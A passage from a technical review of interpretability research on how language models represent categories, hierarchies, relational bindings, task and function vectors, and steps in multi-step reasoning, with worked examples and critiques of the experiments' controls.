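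Simple arithmetic shows why. Whitening pushes the vocabulary vectors towards being at right angles to one another, and could make them exactly perpendicular if a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens. Suppose "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and each category is represented by its centroid. The parent category, containing all three, is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and a made-up child category containing only "toaster" and "penguin" is (½, ½, 0). The child minus the parent is (⅙, ⅙, −⅓), and its dot product with the parent is 1/18 + 1/18 − 1/9 = 0. This dot product is zero for any child category and any parent that contains it, because the parent's average already includes the child's words.

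Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, so the result holds only approximately. But in a space with 2,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically within about 0.02 of zero. The angles between the vectors could count as evidence of a learned hierarchy only if they were closer to 90 degrees than this.

The objection to the test is convincing, but it doesn't show that models lack a geometry for hierarchies. A better test would compare real categories with nonsense ones of the same size and look for a property that only the real ones have.

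*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) suggests a different geometry, in which categories are regions. Each attribute, such as "has feathers", has a direction and a threshold, which together divide the space in two. A category is the region that satisfies all its attributes. "Is a kind of" then means containment. If eagles have every attribute of birds and also hunt, the eagle region lies inside the bird region, because adding a condition can only shrink a region. Since real categories have exceptions, such as birds that can't fly, Xiong replaces the strict regions with degrees of membership.

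### Hierarchies with longer names

Vocabulary vectors can't represent names that take more than one token, such as "Babe Ruth", and they don't change with context. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for hierarchies in middle-layer activations, using places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

Their method builds on relation decoders. For each domain and each level of the hierarchy, they estimated a map from a child's activation to its parent's, for example from "Tokyo" to "Japan". They then ran the map backwards, using an approximate inverse *W*†, to turn each parent's activation *o* into a direction among the children:

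*v* = *W*†(*o* − *b*)

They identified a new place's parent by picking the parent direction with the largest dot product with the place's activation. To change the parent in the model's answer, they subtracted the old parent's direction and added the new one's. They fitted the maps for places using Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa, so a map could not succeed just by memorising one branch of the tree.

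On average across the five domains, this method found the right parent 75% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and steered the model successfully 56% of the time, compared with 55% and 35% for a standard linear classifier. The controls address the kind of objection Golechha and colleagues raised. When Sakata and colleagues shuffled the parents within each level, accuracy in the four models they tested fell from 74–84% to below 2%. Random directions of the same length steered Llama 3.1 8B successfully in only 0.14% of cases.

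High accuracy didn't guarantee a large effect on the model. For organisms, the method found the right parent in Qwen3 14B 80% of the time but successfully steered the model only 12% of the time. For research topics, steering worked in less than 20% of cases in all four models. The interventions changed every layer at once, so they don't show where a model looks up the parent.

Each level has its own map, so the method can give contradictory answers. It placed the Chinese city of Leping in India, but correctly placed it in Eastern Asia and in Asia. It classified a dolphin as a cetacean at one level and as a fish at another. Sakata and colleagues also edited only the direct parent and checked whether the model's answers about higher levels changed to match. They sometimes did, depending on the domain and the model. This is better evidence for a hierarchy than good accuracy at each level, because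 unrelated labels wouldn't produce these changes.

The subspaces had a similar internal arrangement across domains, but the subspaces themselves differed. We therefore shouldn't expect a direction that moves a city's representation from one country to another to have a meaningful effect on a baseball player's representation.

### From binding IDs to a grid

In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that language models use *binding IDs*, which are tags in the activations shared by things that belong together. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) traces current work on binding to this proposal. If a text says that Ana lives in Lima and Ben lives in Cairo, "Ana" and "Lima" might share one tag, and "Ben" and "Cairo" another. To answer where Ben lives, the model would find the city with Ben's tag.

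In 2024, Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt used the tags to read whole statements out of a model's activations. The same year, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui found that the tag reflects the order in which the entities appear, and that changing the tag changes the binding. In 2025, Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues reported that order is only part of the mechanism, because models also retrieve an item through its partner's name or a direct pointer to the item.

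One tag per person stops working when each person has several attributes. Take this text:

"Ana was born in Oslo and lives in Lima. Ben was born in Perth and lives in Cairo."

Both Oslo and Lima belong to Ana, so her tag can't tell them apart. Dai and colleagues propose that the activation at each city records two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation:

| | Born in (relation 1) | Lives in (relation 2) |
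|---|---|---|
| **Ana (entity 1)** | Oslo | Lima |
| **Ben (entity 2)** | Perth | Cairo |

Suppose the prompt continues, "Ana is to Oslo as Ben is to what?" The model gets relation 1 from "Oslo" and entity 2 from "Ben". It combines them at the last token, finds the city in cell (2, 1), and answers "Perth". Dai and colleagues used this indirect question because the model could answer "Where was Ben born?" by matching words in the text.

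### Fitting the grid

Dai and colleagues generated texts about three entities with four relations each, giving 12 attributes per text, and had another language model rewrite them as short stories. The texts covered five subjects, including cities, jobs and products. The researchers recorded the activation at each attribute and used partial least squares to predict two numbers from it, one for the entity and one for the relation. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the fit was best around layer 15 of 32 and was nearly perfect with only two to five components. The attributes formed a grid when plotted along the first two components. The fit was much worse with random labels. Qwen3 8B showed the same pattern.

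The grid in the plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because partial least squares would produce one even if the activations had no such structure. Suppose the four cities in the example had unrelated activations at right angles to one another, with (1, 0, 0, 0) for Oslo, (0, 1, 0, 0) for Lima, and so on. With the relation labels centred at −½ and ½, the method's direction for the relation is (−½, ½, −½, ½). Oslo and Perth project onto it at −½, and Lima and Cairo at ½. The direction for the entity works in the same way, so the cities land on the corners of a square.

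To rule this out, one can leave a cell out of the fit. If the activations really combine an entity part and a relation part, then Cairo's position follows from the other three:

Cairo's cell = Lima's cell + Perth's cell − Oslo's cell

Four unrelated activations would fail this test. Dai and colleagues ran a similar one. They wrote 13 kinds of text, each missing different combinations of entity and relation, and applied the map fitted to one kind to the others. The map mostly transferred, except for the simplest texts, where the relation number alone identified an attribute. This supports a real grid, although the scores average over familiar and unfamiliar cells.

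They also replaced the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 with other increasing sequences, such as 1, 3, 9, 27, and could predict these almost as well. They concluded that the model encodes the order of the cells rather than exact numbers. But with three or more components, a linear map can often assign any four values to four clusters, in any order. The missing control is to predict a scrambled sequence such as 3, 1, 4, 2. If that worked equally well, their result would not be evidence that the model encodes order.

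### Patching the grid

The interventions provide better evidence, because they predict particular answers. Dai and colleagues calculated the average step *s* from one relation number to the next within the fitted subspace, and added it to the activation of the example attribute in the question:

*h*′ = *h* + α*W*ᵀ*s*

Here *W* is the map into the subspace, and α sets the strength. In the example, this would change the relation number at "Oslo" from 1 to 2, so the model should retrieve the answer from cell (2, 2) and favour "Cairo" over "Perth". In their experiments, the original answer's score fell and the predicted answer's score rose, as the account requires. Shifting the entity number at the name, or either number at the last token, tests the other steps of the mechanism. Neither the question nor the patch names the predicted answer, so copying can't easily explain these results.

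Another experiment moved each attribute's activation to many points across the plane and recorded the model's score for that attribute. Every attribute scored highest in its own cell, and the score fell smoothly with distance. This result is less decisive, because the map would look similar if patches did more damage the further they moved an activation.

As a control, Dai and colleagues disturbed the activations along the grid's directions, which sharply reduced the model's accuracy, and along random directions, which hardly changed it. The model therefore depends on this subspace, but like the noise tests on temporal categories, this test provides little evidence about the subspace's layout.

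The grid could help check how a model has interpreted a text. In one set of texts, the nurse lives in Singapore, the CEO lives in Canada, the person in Singapore is male, and the person in Canada is female, so the CEO is a woman, against the stereotype. The entity number read from the activation at "female" identified the right person 94% of the time in texts like this one and 95% of the time in texts that fitted the stereotype. A readout that relied on stereotypes would have done much worse on the texts that went against them. In ordinary documents, Dai and colleagues could find the grid when the passages resembled the texts used to fit it.

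### Meaning or order of mention?

The entity number most likely reflects the order in which the entities first appear in the text. It must come from the text rather than from the meanings of the names, because Dai and colleagues chose the names at random. It isn't simply the distance from the start, because the numbers were still readable in texts that moved back and forth between the entities, where an attribute of the first entity came after attributes of the third.

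The relation number is harder to interpret. In the sample texts about cities, birthplace comes first for the first person and the disliked city comes last. "Relation 4" could therefore stand for the fourth relation mentioned or for dislike.

In one experiment, Dai and colleagues shuffled the attributes of the second and third entities but not the first. A map fitted to the original texts still predicted the relation numbers in the shuffled ones, with an *R*² of around 0.8, so the model was not just counting attributes within each sentence. But the result fits both remaining explanations, because the first entity still introduced the relations in the usual order and the relations kept their meanings.

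The other experiment used texts in which some relations had similar meanings, such as hating one job and disliking another. Attributes under similar relations had similar activations within the grid's subspace, while random subspaces showed this less clearly. So the subspace represents at least some meaning, and it may also represent order.

Varying the order of the facts would show whether the relation number depends on meaning or on order of introduction. Half the texts could introduce the first person's birthplace before their home, and the other half could do the reverse. "Born in" will have the same position in both halves if the number depends on meaning, but will swap places with "lives in" if it depends on order. The result would also show whether researchers can label one of the grid's directions "birthplace" or only "whichever relation came first".

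### Relations with more than two participants

Some relations connect more than an entity and an attribute. In "Ana sold Ben the violin", swapping Ana and Ben changes who gets the violin. Kobrosly (2026), in *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers*, looked for relations with three to six participants in Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters.

The method treats the participants' activations as a single shape. Three vectors in three dimensions have a handedness, given by the sign of their determinant, and swapping any two of them reverses it. Kobrosly found that the signs were more consistent for participants in the same relation than for the same tokens regrouped across relations. The difference was largest when the number of vectors compared matched the number of participants.

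Word order might explain part of this, since the participants in one relation usually appear close together, while regrouped tokens come from different parts of the prompt. A patching experiment gives more direct evidence. Its prompts contained a table of YES and NO markers that determined the answer. In the two larger models, changing the markers' activations to match their relative arrangement in another prompt recovered that prompt's answer, while moving only their average had almost no effect. In that task, at least, those models used the arrangement of several activations, which a probe on any one of them would miss.

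## Procedural categories: the task being performed

A relation such as capital-of becomes a task when a model has to apply it, as in the prompt "Italy → Rome, Japan → Tokyo, France →". Researchers have looked for the activation that represents the task a model infers from such examples.

### Adding and subtracting tasks in recurrent networks

In the late 2010s, neuroscientists trained recurrent networks with 256 units on 20 tasks, most of them common in animal experiments. In a task called Go, each network had to respond in the direction of a stimulus, and in Anti, in the opposite direction. In delayed versions of both tasks, it had to remember the direction for a while before responding. The network had a separate input for each task, called a rule input, which was on only during that task.

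The researchers represented each task by the units' average activity near the end of the stimulus. The step from Go to Delayed Go was very similar to the step from Anti to Delayed Anti, much like the parallel offsets of king–queen and man–woman. Suppose that the first of three coordinates stands for what all four tasks share, the second for reversing the direction and the third for remembering it. Go is then (1, 0, 0), Anti is (1, 1, 0) and Delayed Go is (1, 0, 1), so

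Anti + Delayed Go − Go = (1, 1, 1)

This is the vector for Delayed Anti. Without the subtraction, the sum would be (2, 1, 1), which counts the shared part twice.

The same sum worked on the rule inputs. The networks performed Delayed Anti well when the researchers turned on the inputs for Anti and Delayed Go and set the input for Go to −1, but failed when the researchers didn't subtract Go. A similar sum failed for tasks that involved judging whether two stimuli matched, so only some tasks combined in this way.

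*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* illustrates the idea with a person who has learned to look towards a cue. They could quickly learn to look in the opposite direction by adding an "anti" building block learned earlier. Brains may also reuse parts of tasks. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained monkeys on three related tasks and found that the same subspaces of brain activity represented task-relevant information in several of the tasks.

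The recurrent networks received the task's identity as an input, and training had fixed what each input meant. A language model has no such input, so it must infer the task from the text. The later methods therefore look for a representation of the task that the model forms itself, and test it by inserting it into the model's activations on another prompt.

### Task vectors

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the model compresses the examples into one activation, the task vector, and then applies it to the question. For antonyms, their method works like this:

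1. Write a prompt with several examples and a dummy question, such as "hot → cold, tall → short, early →".
2. Run the model and save the residual stream at the last arrow, partway through the layers. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on a prompt with no examples, "fast →", and replace the activation at the arrow in the same layer with the task vector.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the model answers "slow".

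The dummy question keeps information about "fast" out of the vector. After the replacement, attention heads in later layers can still read "fast" from its own position, so the model has both the task and the question. Hendel and colleagues chose the layer by trying different ones on a separate set of questions. The best layer was at a similar intermediate depth in every model.

Across 18 tasks with one-token answers, seven models using this procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they achieved with the examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor a vector, their accuracy was 10 to 20%. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses this comparison to define when a task vector has formed. The model's accuracy with the vector must be close to its accuracy with the full prompt and higher than its accuracy with the question alone.

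Hendel and colleagues also gave LLaMA examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. Given examples of choosing the last item in a list, the model normally chose the last item 95% of the time. When they inserted the vector for choosing the *first* item, it chose the first 78% of the time. Later layers could still have used the examples in the prompt, but mostly they didn't.

### Function vectors

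A task vector copies the whole residual stream at the arrow, including things unrelated to the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, tried to isolate the task by finding the attention heads that carry it. For antonyms, the steps are:

1. Run the model on many antonym prompts and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, as in "hot → short, tall → cold, fast →", so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
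3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The rise in the probability of "slow" is that head's *indirect effect*. If the probability goes from 0.10 to 0.16, for example, the effect is 0.06.
4. Repeat this for every head, and average each head's effect over many prompts and tasks. This gives its *average indirect effect*.
5. Take the heads with the largest average indirect effects and add up their average outputs from the antonym prompts. The sum is the function vector.
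6. Add the function vector to the residual stream at the last token of "fast →", about a third of the way through the layers.

In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used ten of the 448 attention heads. They ranked the heads by an average over tasks, so the ten heads are the same for every task and only their average outputs differ.

The tests covered six tasks and used only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. On the same questions without examples, adding the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 8.2% to 83.8%. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5%, so selecting the heads made a large difference. The vectors also worked in other prompt formats, though the results varied more.

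A function vector for antonyms must trigger a computation in later layers, because a fixed offset between words can't work in both directions. If adding *v* turned "fast" into "slow" and "slow" into "fast", adding it twice would change nothing, so *v* would have to be zero. The need for later layers fits the finding that function vectors had much less effect when added near the end of the network.

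Function vectors also do more than make certain answers more likely. When converted directly into word probabilities, the antonym vector favoured words such as "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate". Todd and colleagues built another vector that favoured the same 100 words, but its accuracy was only 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original. On the country–capital task, the rebuilt vector reached 58.1% and the original 83.2%. That task has fewer plausible answers, so favouring the names of capitals may be enough to get many of them right.

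### Sums of function vectors

Todd and colleagues then tried the kind of sum that had worked in recurrent networks. In the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", First-Copy returns Italy, First-Capital returns Rome and Last-Copy returns France. The vector for Last-Capital, which should return Paris, is

Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

They compared such sums in GPT-J with vectors extracted from examples of the combined task:

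| Task on the last item | Ten examples in the prompt | Extracted vector | Summed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalize the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Give the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The sum beat the extracted vector on seven of eight tasks and the full prompt on three. Todd and colleagues suggest that choosing a word and transforming it may rely on separate mechanisms, which different parts of the vector could trigger. But the past-tense sum reached only about a third of the full prompt's accuracy, so addition at best roughly describes how the model combines these tasks.

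### Which heads carry the task?

Other methods pick out different heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their output on task prompts departs from their usual output, which requires no patching. On one language task, this method and the average indirect effect agreed on only two of ten heads, but the new method's vectors scored 0.37, compared with 0.27 for the original ones. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes "lexical task heads", which also produce task representations but hardly overlap with function-vector heads in Llama 3.1 8B. The ten heads with the largest effects therefore yield a working vector but do not include every head that represents the task.

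Averaging a head's effects across tasks can also hide heads that matter. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) found that some candidate heads support the correct answer while others suppress it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family. Some heads suppressed the correct answer in one task and supported it in another, so a head with strong effects in both directions could average near zero.

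### Readable everywhere, transferable in one place

If the model works out the task gradually as it reads the examples, a task vector taken from almost any later token might work. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 14 simple tasks in three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Each example had a line beginning "Q:" and a line beginning "A:", so the prompts for every task contained the same formatting tokens.

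They made two measurements at each of these tokens. First, they used a linear probe to predict which of the 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated. Second, they copied the activation to the matching token of a prompt with no examples and checked whether the model could now do the task. They searched for the best layer separately for each token, so a poor result at one token couldn't be due only to using the wrong layer.

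Once the prompt contained a full example, the probe identified the task almost perfectly at every formatting token. In most tasks, though, only the activation at the colon after "A", just before the answer, transferred. Activations at the other formatting tokens gave near-zero accuracy, with a few partial exceptions that probably arose because the answer sometimes began with the same token as the question.

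Different tasks use different words, which would help a probe identify the task but would not help a transfer. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the probing on nine list tasks with a shared vocabulary, and accuracy stayed high. Probes trained on the other tokens also worked at the answer colon. Their accuracy there was 100% for most tasks and 75 to 81% for list operations. The information that probes can decode is therefore still present at the colon, and the transferable representation appears alongside it in a partly different subspace.

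A transfer can fail even when the activation contains the task information. An activation copied to "Q" can affect the answer only if later tokens read it from there, and in a normal prompt they may get the task elsewhere. Copying activations from other tokens to the answer colon avoids this problem. In that test, activations from the colon after "Q" partly restored some tasks, so the distinction between readable and transferable information isn't completely sharp.

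### Tasks that need a running count

Li and colleagues also varied the number of examples from 0 to 32. For 12 of the 14 tasks, accuracy with the vector from the answer colon rose roughly along with the model's normal accuracy. The two exceptions were counting the colour words and counting the fruits in a list of three. The models got much better at both tasks with more examples, but even with 32, the vector recovered less than half of each of the three models' normal accuracy.

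Suppose the task is to count the fruits in the list "lime, newt, bunny", so the answer is one. In a normal prompt, the model processes the examples before the list, so it can use the task when processing each word. In the transfer test, it processes the list without information about the task, and the task vector is inserted only at the colon after the list. That may be enough for choosing the last word, which requires looking back only once, but counting requires combining information from all three words. Even if the vector carries the instruction to count, it can't contain the count itself, because that depends on the list.

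This explanation fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that these tasks need to keep track of an intermediate state. They also point out that overwriting the colon's activation might erase useful work from earlier layers. Erasure can't explain everything, because the counting tasks remained difficult when they added function vectors instead of overwriting the activation. In Qwen3 models, translating English into French and choosing the first of five words also transferred badly. Neither task obviously needs a running state, so poor transfer alone doesn't reliably indicate one.

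Studies of counting give more direct evidence of a running state. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) examines models that count records in a long text by writing them out one at a time, without numbering them. If the activations at each item hold the model's place in the count, copying those from the fourth item onto the third should make the model skip a record. When activations were copied this way at several positions, a Qwen model skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials and a Gemma model in 21 of 30. When the patch used the item's own activations instead, the models skipped a record in 0 and 2 trials, respectively.

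Here again, a model may not use a count that a probe can read from its activations. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), linear probes recover the count from all five models, but only two of the models give the right answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) covers six larger models and finds the count readable at every depth tested. The models did not use this linear readout at the position where they gave the answer. They did use the accumulated count at middle depth, across the positions of the items, so interventions on a running count should be tried there first.

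### One subtask at a time

In one of Li and colleagues' two-part tasks, the model had to give the opposite of the first word and the maker of the second, so the answer to "opponent, iDisk" was "ally, Apple". The vector taken from the colon before the answer supported only the first part. When a task repeated one operation, such as giving three antonyms, the vector's effect often lasted longer.

The second part appeared at the comma in the answer. Replacing the comma's activation with one from the matching comma in a prompt with examples gave 20 to 46% accuracy on the next word, depending on the model. Using the activation from the colon gave less than 1%. The comma's effect didn't extend to later words either. Steering a model through a sequence of different tasks therefore probably requires intervening at each boundary, rather than using a single vector at the start.

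### A task vector as a blended example

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, proposed an explanation of what a task vector contains. They treat each example as a pair of vectors, *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ, related by an unknown matrix: *y*ᵢ = *Wx*ᵢ. In a simplified transformer with linear attention, they proved that training can come to rest at a solution where the arrow's activation is a weighted sum of the examples:

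*x̄* = β₁*x*₁ + … + βₙ*x*ₙ and *ȳ* = β₁*y*₁ + … + βₙ*y*ₙ

The task vector then acts as a single blended example, with question *x̄* and answer *ȳ*. The theory predicts that later examples have more weight, and when Dong and colleagues altered each example in a real model, changing the later ones did shift the vector more. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) also describes the function vector as a sum of contributions from the examples, but finds that their content matters. Function-vector heads attend more to examples that make the task clear. For instance, "sheep → sheep" could illustrate either plurals or copying, while "dog → dogs" rules out copying.

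From a single example, the simplified network's estimate of *W* is proportional to *ȳx̄*ᵀ, a matrix of rank one, so its answer to any question *x* is a multiple of *ȳ*. If a task works in both directions, with *y* = *Wx* and *x* = *Wy*, then both *x* and *y* must be multiples of *ȳ*, so *y* = *cx* for some number *c*. Applying *W* again gives *x* = *c*²*x*, so *c* must be 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore swap two vectors only if they are equal or negatives of each other.

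To test this prediction, Dong and colleagues gave LLaMA 7B tasks that mixed both directions, such as "a → A, B → b":

| Two-way task | Ten examples in the prompt | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Switch between lower and upper case | 100% | 55% |
| Switch between present tense and -ing form | 80% | 41% |
| Switch between singular and plural | 76% | 51% |
| Copy the letter | 100% | 98% |
| Give the antonym | 83% | 73% |

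The vector worked well for each direction of the case task separately, with accuracies of 91% and 99%. In the mixed task, it could produce the right letter but not reliably in the right case. Copying and antonyms were the exceptions, and Dong and colleagues match them to *c* = 1 and *c* = −1.

The proof can't apply literally to a language model, because a model whose answers were all multiples of *ȳ* could not answer "cold" to one question and "slow" to another. A real task vector must therefore rely on word pairs the model already knows. A simpler explanation also fits the results in the table. Switching case requires two operations and a rule for choosing between them, and a single vector may carry a mixture of the operations without the rule. Copying and giving antonyms use the same operation in both directions, so they don't need such a rule. The experiment shows that single vectors have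 a practical limit, but it doesn't establish the cause.

Dong and colleagues tried to relax the limit by inserting a different vector at every arrow in a prompt with examples. With four examples, this raised the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on two-way tasks from 67.2% to 72.5%. Inserting a vector at the last arrow alone gave 70.4%, so the extra vectors added only about two points.

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) found a limit with longer sentences. On questions that the models answered correctly with ten examples, vectors for finding the negating word, such as "not", were about 90% accurate in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3 4B. Vectors for finding the part of the sentence that the word negates were only 0 to 50% accurate.

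Task vectors generally did better than function vectors on the harder task and worked at later layers. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that this may be because a task vector replaces what earlier layers have computed, while a function vector only adds to it. Replacement would help when the earlier computation is wrong for the task, but could hurt when the answer depends on that computation, as it may in counting. Trying both methods makes sense before concluding that a task has no transferable vector.

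### Function vectors for visual relations

The same method works in models that process images. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) gave pictures of several objects to OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL. Each example named one object, and the answer was the object above it or in another fixed relation to it. The word "above" never appeared, so the models had to infer the relation from the pictures. The uninformative prompts used examples with inconsistent relations. Fu and colleagues then built each function vector from the ten heads with the largest average indirect effects.

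They also trained the vectors further on 1,000 pictures while keeping the models' weights fixed. On pictures of objects that had not been used to make or train the vectors, Qwen3-VL scored 21.3% with four examples, 23.3% with the original vector and 72.2% with the trained one. The trained vector's score shows that the model can do much better with the right input. However, the original vector's score is better evidence of what the model represents when given examples, because training may have found a vector that the model would never produce itself.

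Fu and colleagues then combined the vectors for above, below, left and right to handle diagonal relations such as "above left". They showed the model one pair of objects in the new relation and measured the probability *P* of the right answer with each of the four vectors. Each vector's weight was its own *P* divided by the total. If "above" and "left" each gave 0.3 and the other two each gave 0.1, the combined vector would be

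0.375 above + 0.375 left + 0.125 below + 0.125 right

With this vector, Qwen3-VL scored 45.1% on new pictures, compared with 28.7% with four examples in the prompt. OpenFlamingo scored 16.8%, compared with 8.1%. Both models still made many mistakes. But neither set of vectors came from diagonal examples, so the gains show that adding task representations can help with relations between objects in a picture as well as with operations on words.

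## Procedural categories: steps and operations in multi-step reasoning

A task vector can make a model give antonyms, but longer problems need several operations in sequence. Suppose a model is working out the change from a purchase and has just finished its second step. Its activations might encode its *position* in the procedure (the third step comes next) or the *operation* it is about to perform (subtraction). The position doesn't determine the operation, because the third step could be subtraction in one problem and division in another.

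### A region for each step

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, looked for step position in the activations of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base version was trained only to predict text, the Instruct version was further trained to follow instructions, and R1-Distill was trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The prompts contained word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, and required the model to begin each step with a label ("Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on) and to put a marker before the final answer. The researchers recorded the activation at the token just before each label. At each layer, they then trained one linear probe per step to distinguish that step from all the others.

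The probe for Step 1 was over 99% accurate at every layer in all three versions, which is unsurprising because the token before Step 1 is always the end of the prompt. Later steps were harder to identify in early layers. For Step 5, accuracy at the lowest layer ranged from 58% in the base version to 77% in R1-Distill, and accuracy passed 90% only after layer 6.

Probes trained on one version also worked on the others, usually with over 90% accuracy at the best layer, so the base version already had much of this structure before reasoning training. In R1-Distill, a probe identified the end of the reasoning with over 99% accuracy even at the lowest layer, compared with 80% in Instruct. Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes the model enter a "termination" region at an earlier layer. But activations at the lowest layer reflect little beyond the current token, so the probe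 may just be detecting a distinctive line break or punctuation mark at the end of R1-Distill's last step.

### A step, a number or a length?

The probes' success has at least two simpler explanations. The activation before "Step 3" may encode the number 3 because the model is about to print it, or it may encode the length of the text so far, since Step 3 always comes after Step 2.

Sun and colleagues trained control probes on shuffled step labels. These probes averaged only 59% accuracy, which shows that the real probes did more than fit arbitrary labels. The control doesn't rule out either simpler explanation, because a probe that reads the coming number or the length would also fail on shuffled labels.

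A test without formatting instructions gives better evidence of whether the probes rely on the coming number. The Instruct version still wrote "Step" labels in 64.5% of its answers, but the rest used paragraphs, separate lines, single blocks of text or numbered lists. Sun and colleagues applied the original probes at the natural breaks in these answers. In answers without "Step" labels, the probes' accuracy at the best layer was at least 84% for every step. Of these, only the numbered lists, 6.2% of all answers, would have printed a number next, so the coming number can't fully explain the probes' accuracy.

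These accuracies are hard to interpret, though. Most of these formats had five to eight segments per answer, so a probe that always answered "not Step 3" would be right more than 80% of the time unless the test data were balanced. Training gave extra weight to the rarer class, which discourages this strategy and may explain why the shuffled probes scored so far below 80%. Reporting the AUC would have avoided the problem of unequal classes. Choosing the best of 32 layers also raises the scores. For Step 5 in answers without "Step" labels, accuracy was 88% at the best layer but averaged 75% across layers.

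The free-format test doesn't rule out length as an explanation, because the third paragraph also comes later than the second. Transfer between models is some evidence against a related explanation, that the probes read the fraction of the solution completed. Instruct wrote 4.5 steps on average and R1-Distill wrote 6.9, so Step 4 tends to come near the end for Instruct and in the middle for R1-Distill. The probes also reached at least 85% at the best layer on harder mathematics problems and on general-knowledge questions, where the steps may have different lengths. But Sun and colleagues did not compare different steps that begin after the same number of tokens.

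Two changes to the prompt would help distinguish between the explanations. Asking the model to number its steps from 4 would show whether a probe classifies the first step by its printed number or by its place in the sequence. Padding some early steps with extra words, so that Step 2 in one answer begins as late as Step 4 in another, would show whether the probe relies on how far into the answer a step begins. Even if the probes passed both tests, they might be detecting a count of items rather than progress through an argument, so it would be useful to compare their results on a numbered shopping list.

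### Predicting and steering the outcome

Sun and colleagues also tried to predict whether the Instruct version's final answer would be correct. They combined the activation just before the answer marker with the change in activation over the last step. A linear classifier trained on these features reached an AUC of up to 0.87, while features from the first few steps gave about 0.63.

Here the controls do address length. A classifier that used only the number of steps had an AUC of 0.65, and one that used the model's word probabilities at the step boundaries had an AUC of 0.77. When the researchers balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect solutions, the activation features still had an AUC of 0.85.

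It is less clear that the path between steps matters. In repeated runs, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.86 using only the activation before the answer marker, and 0.85 when it also used the change over the last step. By that point the model has finished its working, so the classifier is scoring a nearly complete solution. Its AUC was much lower on the harder mathematics problems (0.73), general-knowledge questions (0.64) and GSM8K answers in free format (0.60).

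To steer the length of the reasoning, the researchers averaged the difference between the activation before the answer marker and the activations before the steps. Adding this vector shortened the reasoning, and subtracting it lengthened it. Accuracy changed by about 1% at moderate strengths, but at high strengths the model repeated itself in loops. Another intervention pulled activations back towards the average path of correct solutions whenever they strayed too far. It raised accuracy from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems but made almost no difference on problems with five steps or fewer.

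The length results are good evidence that later layers respond to a direction associated with finishing, but they don't show that the model uses the separate regions for Steps 2, 3 and 4. One could test this by moving an activation from the Step 2 region to the Step 4 region and checking whether the model skips ahead, as models did in the experiments on counting records.

### Finding operations with AlgoTrace

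Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoTrace*, looked for operations instead of positions. Their main problem was the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip that visits every city once. They also used logic puzzles, route-finding in networks and questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They mostly studied the language model Phi-4 and its reasoning-trained version, Phi-4-Reasoning. Their method has four steps:

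1. **Cluster.** Record the layer-17 activation at every token in several solutions, and use k-means to sort the activations into 50 clusters.
2. **Label.** Sample 50 tokens from each cluster and show them to the language model GPT-4o, with the 15 tokens on either side of each. Ask for a phrase of at most ten words that describes the tokens' algorithmic role.
3. **Extract a vector.** Choose 35 of the model's 1,600 attention heads by the function-vector method, using six simple tasks such as antonyms, and average their outputs over the tokens in a cluster.
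4. **Inject.** Steer with the vector while the model writes a solution, and measure whether the expected behaviour becomes more common.

The labelling prompt asks for the algorithmic role of every cluster, so even a cluster of commas would get a label. A language model later sorted 46 clusters from Phi-4-Reasoning's solutions and classed eight as linguistic patterns, such as punctuation or city names.

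GPT-4o also receives only the text, so its label describes the solution's text near a token, which may not be what the model is computing there. The 15 tokens after each sampled token can also influence the label. For example, one cluster consisted mostly of total route distances, but Lippl and colleagues named it "compare or verify" because comparisons usually came next.

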